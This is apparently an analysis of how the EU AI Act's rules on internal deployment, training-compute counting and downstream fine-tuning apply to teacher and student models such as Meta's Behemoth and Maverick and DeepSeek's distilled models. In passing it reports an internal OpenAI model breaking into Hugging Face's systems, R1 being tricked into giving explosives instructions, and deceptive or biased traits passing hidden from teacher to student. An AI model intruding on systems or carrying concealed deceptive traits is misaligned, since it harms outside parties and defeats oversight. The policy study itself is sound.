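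The AI Office could ask Meta about Behemoth in either case, since Meta holds the records. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice. The European Commission warns in the Guidelines that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, including about changes they make during a model's lifecycle.

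### When an internal model counts as on the market

Whether Meta has duties for Behemoth itself depends on what "placing on the market" means. The Act defines this as making a model available on the EU market for the first time, and "making available" as supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. In ordinary language, a model that only its developer's employees can use is not on any market.

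Recital 97, part of the explanatory introduction to the Act, exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. In its Guidelines, the Commission counts a company as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that built its own large model and used it to decide on loans would be covered, even if customers never used the model directly.

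The Commission's inference from the recital to this example is open to challenge. Exempting harmless internal uses does not necessarily bring all other internal uses within the Act. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article still requires supply on the EU market.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; revised May 2026), a legal commentary, examines how far the Act applies to AI used inside the company that developed it. Pistillo first considers a wide reading of "commercial activity" that includes use in the developer's own business. The EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation defines the phrase similarly. But he doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of "placing on the market", and it would leave little difference between that term and "putting into service", which the Act uses for AI systems.

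Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market. Most internal use involves a system, because employees need an interface and the model often needs access to files, tools and computing power. The developer's duties for the model would therefore begin when it puts that system into service. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems built on weak models but not those built on the most capable ones.

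The main objection comes from Article 2, which defines the Act's scope. It mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for AI systems, but only placing on the market for general-purpose models. Lawmakers may have intended this difference. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, acknowledges in its summary of the argument that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models.

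The system must also be for the company's own use in the EU, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of this condition is unclear. If engineers in California run a teacher on American servers and train the student there, only the student reaches the EU. Article 2 also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the teacher's direct output is training data, which the company uses in America.

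### The exceptions for research and development

A company could also rely on the Act's exceptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models that a developer creates and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo distinguishes this from research aimed at products using two criteria borrowed from the EU's chemicals regulation, the scale of the work and its purpose. His examples of scientific work include small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive to study deception. Work to improve a company's training methods would count as product research.

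The scale criterion is doubtful, as Pistillo concedes, because some purely scientific projects are very large, but purpose is enough to decide this case. Meta used Behemoth to improve models that it released to developers and built into its own assistant, so scientific research was not Behemoth's only purpose.

Article 2(8) is more useful to Meta because it excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model likewise leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Training Maverick was clearly development activity on Maverick. According to Pistillo, however, Article 2(8) covers work done to develop a model, but not the use of a finished model for research. On that reading, the exception for Maverick's development would not automatically extend to the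 teacher model used in it.

Behemoth is a poor test of this argument because it was not finished. Many of the probabilities used to train Maverick were by-products of Behemoth's training, which was development activity. A company that finishes a model, runs it on internal servers and uses it to generate training examples for a year has a much weaker claim to the exception.

### Is producing training data an essential process?

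The Commission's example of internal processes could cover a teacher model directly, without the argument about AI systems. The Guidelines do not mention training data in this context, so whether the example applies depends on what "essential for providing a product or service" means.

Companies' descriptions of their own work give some support to a broad interpretation of the rules. Meta attributes the quality of the Llama 4 models to distillation from Behemoth, a larger unreleased model. A student model trained mainly on a teacher's outputs would not exist in anything like its present form without that teacher. The link also matters for safety, because the teacher's faults can reach every customer of the student.

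But a process can improve a product without being essential to it. Meta could have trained Maverick on ordinary text alone and released a somewhat worse model. The example's wording also suggests a process that continues while the company provides the service, like the bank's loan decisions, whereas a company can switch off a teacher model once training ends and the student will still work. The broad interpretation would also be hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), because it would treat an ordinary step in developing one model as the market launch of another.

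The narrower interpretation is more convincing for Behemoth. The broad one is stronger when a finished teacher supplies most of a student's training data and keeps supplying more for each update, because the teacher is then part of how the company maintains its product. If the Commission adopted the broad interpretation, the duties in Article 53 would apply to the teacher itself, as would those in Article 55 if the teacher posed systemic risk.

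### Unreleased models in late 2026

Companies now use unreleased models for much more than teaching other models, and the legal question has become more urgent. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in February and March 2026. He also quotes Anthropic as saying that it uses existing Claude models to help develop later ones. Recital 110 of the Act lists models that train other models among the possible sources of systemic risk, so lawmakers were aware of the issue but wrote no specific rule for it.

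Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, returned to the question in September after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act. The break-in shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and this strengthens the policy case for covering internal models. But it does not settle whether a model that only produces training data is on the market.

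The Commission may learn of some teacher models before they are trained. The Guidelines require a provider to estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run, so the duty to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model can arise before training starts. But this duty falls on providers, and a company that plans from the outset to keep a teacher in-house can argue that it is not a provider. The Commission might then first learn of the teacher from the documentation of a student model already on the market.

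## How compute is counted when a teacher is involved

Only providers of systemic-risk models have to look for risks such as a readiness to deceive, and a model is usually classed as one because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That total is fairly easy to define for a model trained on ordinary text, but harder when there is a teacher, because much of the computation goes into training or running a different model. For Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta trained partly on the outputs of the larger, unreleased Behemoth, the total could be about 2 × 10^24 FLOP or more than 5 × 10^25, depending on which computation is included. The Commission's rules on what to include are in section A.1 of the annex to its Guidelines.

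### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission gives "training compute" two meanings. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a systemic-risk model, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model, which is broader. The broader meaning also applies when a provider checks whether its model counts as a systemic-risk model.

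The narrow meaning leaves out the teacher's compute. Suppose a company trains a student with one billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text, all generated by a teacher with 100 billion parameters. Training the student takes about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 10^24 FLOP, over thirty times as much, but that compute does not directly update the student's weights. The student therefore stays below 10^23 FLOP and would not normally count as a general-purpose model.

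It would have counted under the consultation draft of the Commission's Guidelines, which proposed a threshold of 10^22 (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission explains in a footnote that several of its original example models were below 10^23, but that universities and non-profits had built them purely for research, so they were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

The broad meaning comes from recital 111 of the Act, which includes computation for all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and names synthetic data generation as one of them. The Commission concludes from this that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of compute that counts and compute that does not, but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly.

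### What counts towards 10^25

Several of the examples refer to forward passes, in which a model calculates an output from an input without changing its weights.

| Computation | Does it count? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model itself | Yes | It directly updates the parameters |
| Forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed the discarded samples to find the good ones |
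| Training existing weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Yes | None beyond the general rule |
| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | None |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | None |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They do not make the model more capable |
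| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |

In the Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But if an experiment in generating data fails and the developer throws away all the results, none of that compute counts. Many projects will fall between these two cases. For example, a developer might generate ten batches with different instructions and keep only one, and could describe the other nine as discarded samples or as failed experiments.

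The Commission does not say why it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, but there are plausible reasons. A student is usually weaker than its teacher, so adding the teacher's full training compute would overstate the student's capabilities. A company that trains ten students from one teacher would also have to count the same training run ten times. And a developer that uses another company's model as a teacher rarely knows how much compute went into it.

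### Weights bring their compute with them

Under these rules, if a student starts from another model's weights, all the compute used to train those weights counts towards the student's total. If it learns from another model's outputs, only the part of that model's compute used to produce the outputs counts, and only if the outputs are not public.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that the count for a distilled or quantised model must include the compute used to create the original. This is right for quantisation, which stores a model's existing weights less precisely to save memory, but wrong for distillation, because the annex expressly excludes the parent's training. The post also concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models whenever the larger original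 was one. That does not follow for distilled models, because the count for ordinary models includes only compute that directly updates the student's own weights.

A student model would not need its own compute count if it were legally the same model as its teacher. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) read section 2.2 of the Guidelines as treating the two as one model whenever the original provider does the distilling. However, Llama 4 Maverick had its own large pre-training run, which is a reason not to treat it as the same model as its teacher.

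### The figures for Llama 4

The Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. One of the two methods it describes starts from the model's architecture. For each token, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights and takes about four more operations per parameter. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations in total, while only running the model takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens.

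The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Llama 4 models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. According to Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 Herd*, Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, while Behemoth has nearly two trillion and uses 288 billion. The smaller numbers are the right ones for the formula, because using all 400 billion parameters would make Maverick's result more than twenty times too high and wrongly put it above 10^25.

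Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's figure of about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick's pre-training. For Behemoth, the announcement gives only the size of the overall data mixture, more than 30 trillion tokens, so the last row of this table is a rough estimate.

| Computation | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training Maverick | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |
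| Running Behemoth over the same text | 2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Training Behemoth | 6 × 288 billion × 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 |

Maverick's own training used less than a quarter of the threshold compute. If Behemoth's forward passes also count, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25, and the Act presumes that Maverick belongs in the stricter tier. Even if that estimate were 30% too high, the total would be just above 10^25. Counting Behemoth's own training would put Maverick far above the threshold, but the annex excludes it.

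The Commission's other method calculates compute from hardware use. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page reproduces Meta's figure of 2.38 million hours on H100 chips for Maverick's pre-training. Meta reports that each chip performed 390 trillion operations per second in Behemoth's pre-training. At that speed, Maverick's pre-training would have used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is about 50% more than the estimate from the architecture, perhaps because Maverick's training used the chips less efficiently, but it is still well below the threshold. The reported hours cannot include all of Behemoth's forward passes, which would have taken about nine million chip hours at the same speed. An estimate based on the published hours would therefore omit most of the compute that may count.

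Forward passes that Meta ran on Behemoth only to teach Maverick should count toward Maverick's compute. The general rule counts all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and Meta credits the probabilities Behemoth produced with improving Maverick. The exclusion for parent models covers only the compute used to train them. A provider could object that probabilities for existing text are not synthetic data in the usual sense, but the general rule applies either way.

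### When one forward pass serves two models

Meta ran extra forward passes for Maverick only for new material in the training text. The other passes came from Behemoth's own pre-training, and two of the Commission's examples apply to them. These passes were part of training a parent model, which the Commission does not count, but they also produced material for training the student, which it does count.

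Maverick's tier may depend on which of the teacher's passes count. If all of them count, the total is about 1.5 × 10^25. If only the extra passes count, the total stays below 9 × 10^24. Meta says that it reused existing passes for the majority of the data, so the extra ones covered less than half of the tokens and add less than 6.4 × 10^24. The total would cross the threshold only if the passes that count covered at least about 13.5 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens.

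Counting the shared passes fits the purpose of the rule better than leaving them out, though the Guidelines do not settle the question. The general rule counts compute that contributed to the student's capabilities, even if the developer would have used it anyway. If the shared passes were left out, two identical students could be in different tiers because one developer saved the teacher's probabilities during training and another ran the finished teacher again. The arguments for leaving them out are that Meta would have made these passes even if Maverick had never existed, and that the exclusion for training a parent model has no exception for passes with a second use.

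A provider that chooses the lower figure may never have to justify it. Notifications to the European Commission must state the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it, but a provider whose estimate is 9 × 10^24 has no duty to notify. The Commission still expects providers to document the assumptions behind their estimates, so the AI Office could find out how a provider treated shared passes by asking.

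### Publishing a dataset to lower the count

The exclusion for public synthetic data also means that publishing a student's training data can move the student below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company uses a teacher with 200 billion parameters to write 20 trillion tokens, then trains a 50-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes about 6 × 10^24. The total exceeds the threshold of 10^25, so the Act presumes that the student has systemic risk. If the company puts the text on a public website, the compute used to generate it no longer counts and the student falls below the threshold, although its weights, capabilities and inherited traits are the same.

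The Commission's reason for the exclusion is that public synthetic data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web and cannot tell which pages a model wrote, but not for a company that generated the data itself and knows how much compute it used. The Guidelines make no exception for that company, and they do not specify whether the data must already be public when training starts.

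Publishing the data has some public benefit, because outsiders could search it for visible traits. It also gives competitors an expensive dataset for free, which will deter many companies from publishing. But a company just above the threshold might value the dataset less than avoiding the duties in Article 55.

### Teachers available only through an API

Many developers use a teacher that another company offers only through an API, an interface through which software sends questions and receives answers. They usually don't know how much compute went into training the teacher, and the annex doesn't require them to find out. They need to estimate only the compute used in the forward passes that produced their data.

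That calculation requires the number of tokens and the number of parameters the teacher uses for each token. The developer can find the number of tokens on its bill, but companies that sell access to closed models often keep the models' sizes secret. The annex has no fallback for this, although the Commission offers one to companies that modify someone else's model and cannot learn its compute.

A deliberately high guess at the teacher's size is usually enough. Suppose a developer buys 10 billion tokens and assumes that the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token. The forward passes come to 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. With a teacher of that size, purchased data alone would reach the threshold only at 5 trillion tokens, which would cost $50 million at $10 per million tokens. Only a developer whose other training already brings it close to the threshold needs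 a better figure. It could ask the teacher's provider or, if the teacher is available for download, look up its architecture. If it has to notify the Commission, it must describe any approximations it made for lack of precise information.

This would be much harder if the teacher's training counted as well. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry response to the draft Guidelines, makes a similar point about companies that modify models. It notes that under the draft Code of Practice, providers would disclose their training compute only to the authorities because the figure can be highly sensitive.

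### Criticism of the threshold

Critics questioned the compute threshold before the Guidelines existed. The threshold is based on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable and therefore potentially more dangerous. In February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* listed distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient training among the developments undermining the threshold. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability because a student can acquire abilities that took far more compute to develop in the teacher.

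*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a company could avoid the stricter rules by training a teacher above the compute threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student that stays below. The paper suggests that the EU could either apply the stricter rules to any student whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or take into account that distillation and similar methods may reduce the compute a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten.

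Either remedy could put Maverick in the stricter tier without counting Behemoth's forward passes. The first would do so because Behemoth's training exceeds 10^25 by the estimate above. The second would do so if distillation cuts compute tenfold, since Maverick's own 2.2 × 10^24 would then count as 2.2 × 10^25. But the size of the reduction is uncertain. One set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite found that the best distilled models matched conventionally trained ones with 60% less compute, which would raise Maverick's figure only to 5.6 × 10^24, still below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such reductions.

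A rule based on the teacher would need no such estimate, but it would cover far too many models. A travel agency's small model would fall under the Act's strictest duties because one of the world's largest models had written the sample answers it was trained on. The agency would also have to know whether its supplier's model exceeded the threshold.

Such a rule has some merit for inherited traits, however, because traits can pass to a student with very little compute. In one of the experiments by Feng and colleagues, 25,800 number sequences were enough to give a student a strong preference for cats. Even if each sequence had 100 tokens and the teacher used a trillion parameters, generating them would take about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the threshold. Adjusting the student's compute for efficiency would make the count reflect its capabilities better, but still wouldn't show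 what it had picked up from the teacher.

Meyers and colleagues object to relying on compute at all. They wrote their paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, with support from members including Amazon and Microsoft, which would be affected by changes to the threshold. They think a simple numerical test encourages companies and regulators to argue about the number instead of the risk, and gives companies a reason to manipulate the number. They also think a smaller model derived from one above the threshold is likely to inherit its risks, even if its own compute is below 10^25.

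They mention the number of users as another simple measure, since more people are exposed to a widely used model. User numbers would be easier to measure and harder to manipulate, and distillation would not affect them. But a company knows its user numbers only after release, while it can estimate compute before training begins. A threshold based on users therefore could not require a risk assessment before the first release.

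### Industry's objection to counting synthetic data

The industry response to the draft Guidelines, by contrast, asked the Commission not to count the compute for synthetic data at all. It argued that developers seldom use an entire generated dataset in the final training run and cannot technically isolate the compute behind the parts they do use. It also proposed raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26, arguing that the current figure covers less capable models than lawmakers intended.

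The Commission kept the rule. Its decision to include discarded samples partly addresses the objection, because developers do not have to trace which samples they kept. But they still need records of every relevant generation run, sometimes from several teams over several years, and they still have to separate discarded samples from failed experiments.

Dropping synthetic data from the count would also have removed most of the teacher's contribution. A developer could then have trained a student entirely on the outputs of a very large private model and counted only the student's own training. On the figures above, Maverick would have been safely below the threshold. If the threshold had been 10^26, even Behemoth would have fallen below it, because its own training comes to about half that amount.

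### How capability can override compute

The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It uses compute mainly for practical reasons. A single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and most providers can estimate it without much difficulty. Testing everything a general-purpose model can do would be far harder, especially for small companies.

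The 10^23 compute threshold also has exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even above that figure. The small student in the earlier example is below it, but might still count as general-purpose if distillation had made it unusually versatile. The Commission expects such exceptions to be rare.

A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The provider must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk, because the Commission treats those measures as part of complying with Article 55.

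This procedure would probably help a model like Maverick. A model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the technology improves. In April 2025, Meta compared Maverick with GPT-4o, but much stronger models have appeared since. The Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and 1.5 × 10^25 is not far above it. If the Commission accepted the argument, Article 55 would no longer require Meta to assess what Maverick might have inherited from Behemoth, even though a model without advanced capabilities can still have dangerous traits.

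The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and the types of input and output among these criteria. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

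Designation is therefore the Act's main way of dealing with a highly capable student that stays below the 10^25 FLOP threshold because most of the compute was spent on its teacher. The Commission can designate a model without deciding which forward passes count, but it has to notice the model first. A provider that trains a new model has to notify the Commission only if the compute exceeds the threshold, unless the Commission adopts further criteria by a delegated act. Because designation depends on capabilities or impact, a trait inherited from a powerful teacher is not enough on its own to bring a student into the stricter tier.

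## DeepSeek's distilled models: when fine-tuning makes someone a provider

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. DeepSeek also released, under its own name, six smaller models that it had made by fine-tuning other companies' models on R1's worked solutions and other examples. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two from Meta's Llama 3 series. The six models could inherit traits both from their original weights, which came from Alibaba or Meta, and from their new training data, which came from DeepSeek's models.

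DeepSeek developed R1 and is clearly its provider. It is less clear whether DeepSeek is also the provider of the six distilled models, because it only modified existing models to make them. If DeepSeek is not their provider, the AI Act's model rules do not require it to disclose how it trained them.

### How DeepSeek made the students

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the training set contained 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. About 600,000 were solutions to problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. An unfinished version of R1 wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones and removed text that was hard to read or mixed languages. The remaining 200,000 or so covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, and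 had V3 write out the reasoning for others.

The teachers were therefore an early R1 and V3, and the finished R1 trained on the same examples as the students. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. A habit in one of the Llama students could have come from Meta's, DeepSeek's or OpenAI's models.

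DeepSeek did not train the distilled models with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that had produced R1's reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that they still outperformed small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly with that method.

Fine-tuning one company's model on another model's answers is now routine, and the resulting student models are often fine-tuned again. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) describes doing this with an 8-billion-parameter student, which is small enough to train on a single graphics chip. It identifies the student's base model as Qwen2.5, whereas *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists the 8-billion-parameter student as a Llama model. The risk of hidden inheritance is harder to judge when even people who work with these models can disagree about their ancestry.

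### The one-third rule

The Act mentions that developers may fine-tune a model into a new one, but it does not settle who is then responsible, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's Guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model (a downstream modifier) becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission borrows this idea from its guide to EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

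The Commission uses compute as an indicator of significant change. A modifier normally becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model. For ordinary models, only compute that directly updates the weights counts.

A modifier may be unable to find out or estimate the original's compute. The Commission then replaces the threshold with a fixed figure:

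- about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, which is a third of 10^25;
- about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, which is a third of 10^23.

For a base model above its tier's compute threshold, the fixed figure is always lower than a third of the compute actually used to train the model. Suppose a provider trained an ordinary model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP but kept that total secret. A modifier who knew the total could use up to 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, while one who could not estimate it would reach the limit at a thirtieth of that amount. A provider that keeps its training compute secret can therefore expose its customers to duties they would not otherwise have.

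The rule does not apply to the original provider or to anyone working on its behalf. If Alibaba itself had fine-tuned Qwen on DeepSeek's examples, the fine-tuning would have been part of Qwen's lifecycle, and Alibaba would have been responsible for it no matter how little compute it used.

It can also be unclear who modified a model. Many companies fine-tune closed models through an online service, supplying the examples while the model's provider runs the training and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor here. A travel agency that used such a service might therefore not count as the modifier, and the company that runs the service might remain responsible for the customised model.

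### How far DeepSeek was from the threshold

The formula used for Llama 4's training compute also works here. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights does not change how many parameters it has, so that number cancels out:

modification ÷ original = (6 × parameters × fine-tuning tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × pre-training tokens) = fine-tuning tokens ÷ pre-training tokens

DeepSeek's examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens (804,745 × 5,355). DeepSeek went through them two or three times, for a total of at most 12.9 billion tokens. That is about 0.07% of the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen2.5's pre-training data. To exceed a third of that figure, DeepSeek would have needed more than 6 trillion tokens, over 460 times as many as it used.

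For the student with 32 billion parameters, the figures are as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5's pre-training | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| One-third threshold | 3.5 × 10^24 ÷ 3 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Fixed threshold if the original's compute is unknown | 10^23 ÷ 3 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning | 6 × 32 billion × 12.9 billion | 2.5 × 10^21 |

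The calculation assumes that every token in the examples counts and that a token takes the same compute in both kinds of training. It leaves out any training Alibaba did after general pre-training, including the extra mathematical training behind the two smallest Qwen students. Counting that training would make DeepSeek's share even smaller. The conclusion would hold even if the 18 trillion figure were far too high, because DeepSeek would have crossed the threshold only if Alibaba had trained Qwen on fewer than 39 billion tokens. For the Llama students, whose base models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the share is about 0.09%.

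The fixed threshold would not change the outcome either. Fine-tuning the largest student, which has 70 billion parameters, took about 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a sixth of the threshold. So DeepSeek is not the provider of any of the six students by the Commission's indicator.

### Why the teacher does not affect the result

The ratio in Section 3.2 measures how much a modifier changes the base model. R1 supplied much of the new behaviour, but its training is not counted on either side of the ratio because R1 is not the model being modified. The result would be the same if human experts, or a model with a tendency to deceive, had written the 800,000 examples.

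Whether the teacher is classified as a systemic-risk model makes no difference either. If a developer fine-tuned an ordinary base model on the outputs of a systemic-risk model, the indicator would still depend only on the compute used for fine-tuning and the compute used to train the base model.

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) argues that the law should take more account of the teacher. Under its proposal, a model distilled from one above a compute threshold would be presumed to have the same generality and capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. This would help where the teacher is a systemic-risk model, but R1 probably isn't one. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion pre-training tokens for V3, R1's base, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training compute. Unless later training used more than twice that amount,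 R1 is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Traits can also pass to a student with very little compute. Conmy's Llama student picked up political censorship from about 20,000 answers, and DeepSeek used about forty times as many examples. The size of DeepSeek's data set would therefore not have prevented its students from inheriting R1's political habits, though this does not prove that they did.

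### What a modifier owes, and what goes undocumented

A modifier that does become a provider has fairly light duties. The European Commission follows recital 109 of the Act, which limits these duties to the modification. The technical documentation and the information for system providers need to describe only the changes, including new sources of training data. The copyright policy and the training data summary need to cover only the data used for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, and the usual open-source exemptions apply.

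If a modifier becomes a provider and the base is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes in its Guidelines that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. On its reading, the modifier therefore has the additional duties of notifying the Commission and complying with Article 55.

These limited duties would suit inherited traits quite well. If DeepSeek had become the students' provider, its summaries would have had to cover the 800,000 examples, though how much a summary reveals about a teacher depends on the template's fields. The deadline would have been August 2027, as with Llama 4.

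A modifier below the threshold does not have to provide documentation or a summary, so it does not have to name the teacher model. Alibaba's summary for Qwen2.5 would cover only the data that Alibaba used, which did not include DeepSeek's examples. A company that builds one of the student models into a product has a right to information only from the model's provider. If that provider is still Alibaba, it can explain how it trained Qwen but not what the student learned from R1.

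The public knows which model was the teacher because DeepSeek chose to disclose it. The paper describes the training examples, and names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B include both the teacher and the base model. Another company could follow the same procedure and sell the result as "Assistant 32B" without breaching Article 53.

### Could a small modification count anyway?

The test is whether the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indicator of that. The Commission says throughout the Guidelines that cases need individual assessment. Technology's Legal Edge reads the modifier rule the same way, but criticises the lack of detail about what "significant" means. A modification using far less than a third of the original model's training compute could therefore, in principle, make someone a provider.

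The Commission's other statements suggest that it will rarely use this possibility. Its General FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original model's compute. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* also presents the figure as a firm condition. Section 3.2 lacks the express exceptions that the Guidelines allow for the 10^23 threshold. The AI Office's more recent FAQ may be more flexible. According to CADE, it explains how responsibility can shift depending on how much the model is modified and who has operational control of the resulting system.

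DeepSeek's results show why a test based only on compute is hard to defend as a measure of capability. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the students reason better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same base models. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero from V3's base using only reinforcement learning, which raised its accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. That training involved 10,400 steps with 512 answers each. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the total would have been about 210 billion tokens, equivalent to 1.4% of V3's pre-training data. DeepSeek was working on its own model, so the modifier rule did not apply. But an outsider who did the same training would have greatly changed what the model could do while staying far below the threshold.

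One can therefore reasonably argue from the wording of the underlying test that DeepSeek became the provider of its student models. But many successful fine-tunes make a model much better at something, and if each of them created a new provider, the Commission could hardly describe new providers as exceptional.

The qualitative test is harder to apply to a change in traits than to a change in skill. It refers to generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and a bias or a habit of denying historical facts is neither of the first two. Such a trait could affect systemic risk, but the Act defines that as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. If a developer fine-tunes an ordinary model on a few thousand answers from a deceptive teacher, and the student becomes deceptive without gaining any new skill, even a broad reading of the test would probably not make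 that developer a provider.

The outcome could differ if the base model were a systemic-risk model, because a new readiness to deceive might then significantly change its systemic risk. The European Commission justifies duties for large modifications partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how they change the risk. This seems to imply that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But a provider that publishes its model's weights cannot know which teacher models other people will use to fine-tune it.

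### Alternatives to a pure compute test

Hacker and Holweg propose another way for a company to become a provider, which would apply to DeepSeek directly. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system takes on the duties of that system's provider. They argue that the same should hold for general-purpose models, because the public's trust in a company extends to models that carry its name. The Act's definition of a provider includes a company that markets a model "under its own name or trademark", but only if the company also developed the model or had it developed, and Article 25 covers only high-risk systems. The branding rule would also be easy to avoid, since by Hacker and Holweg's own account, using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" should be enough to escape it.

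Hacker and Holweg's main proposal combines the compute threshold with a check called consequence scanning. A modifier below the one-third threshold would still have to consider what could go wrong as a result of the modification, and would become a provider if it found major risks. Ordinary industrial data would usually pass the check, while data known to contain hate speech or strong bias would not. They developed the test in response to the consultation draft of the Guidelines, but the final version kept the one-third threshold. They stress that fine-tuning on even a small data set can make a model misaligned, so a modification can't be assumed harmless because it is small.

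DeepSeek might have had a risk to report in such a check. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous instructions, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning makes such plans more workable. A student model trained on the same reasoning examples might pose a similar risk.

Consequence scanning would work less well for hidden inheritance, because a modifier would probably treat the owl teacher's number sequences like ordinary industrial data. The scan would also have to cover the teacher and its relationship to the base model.

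### Why the Commission set the threshold so high

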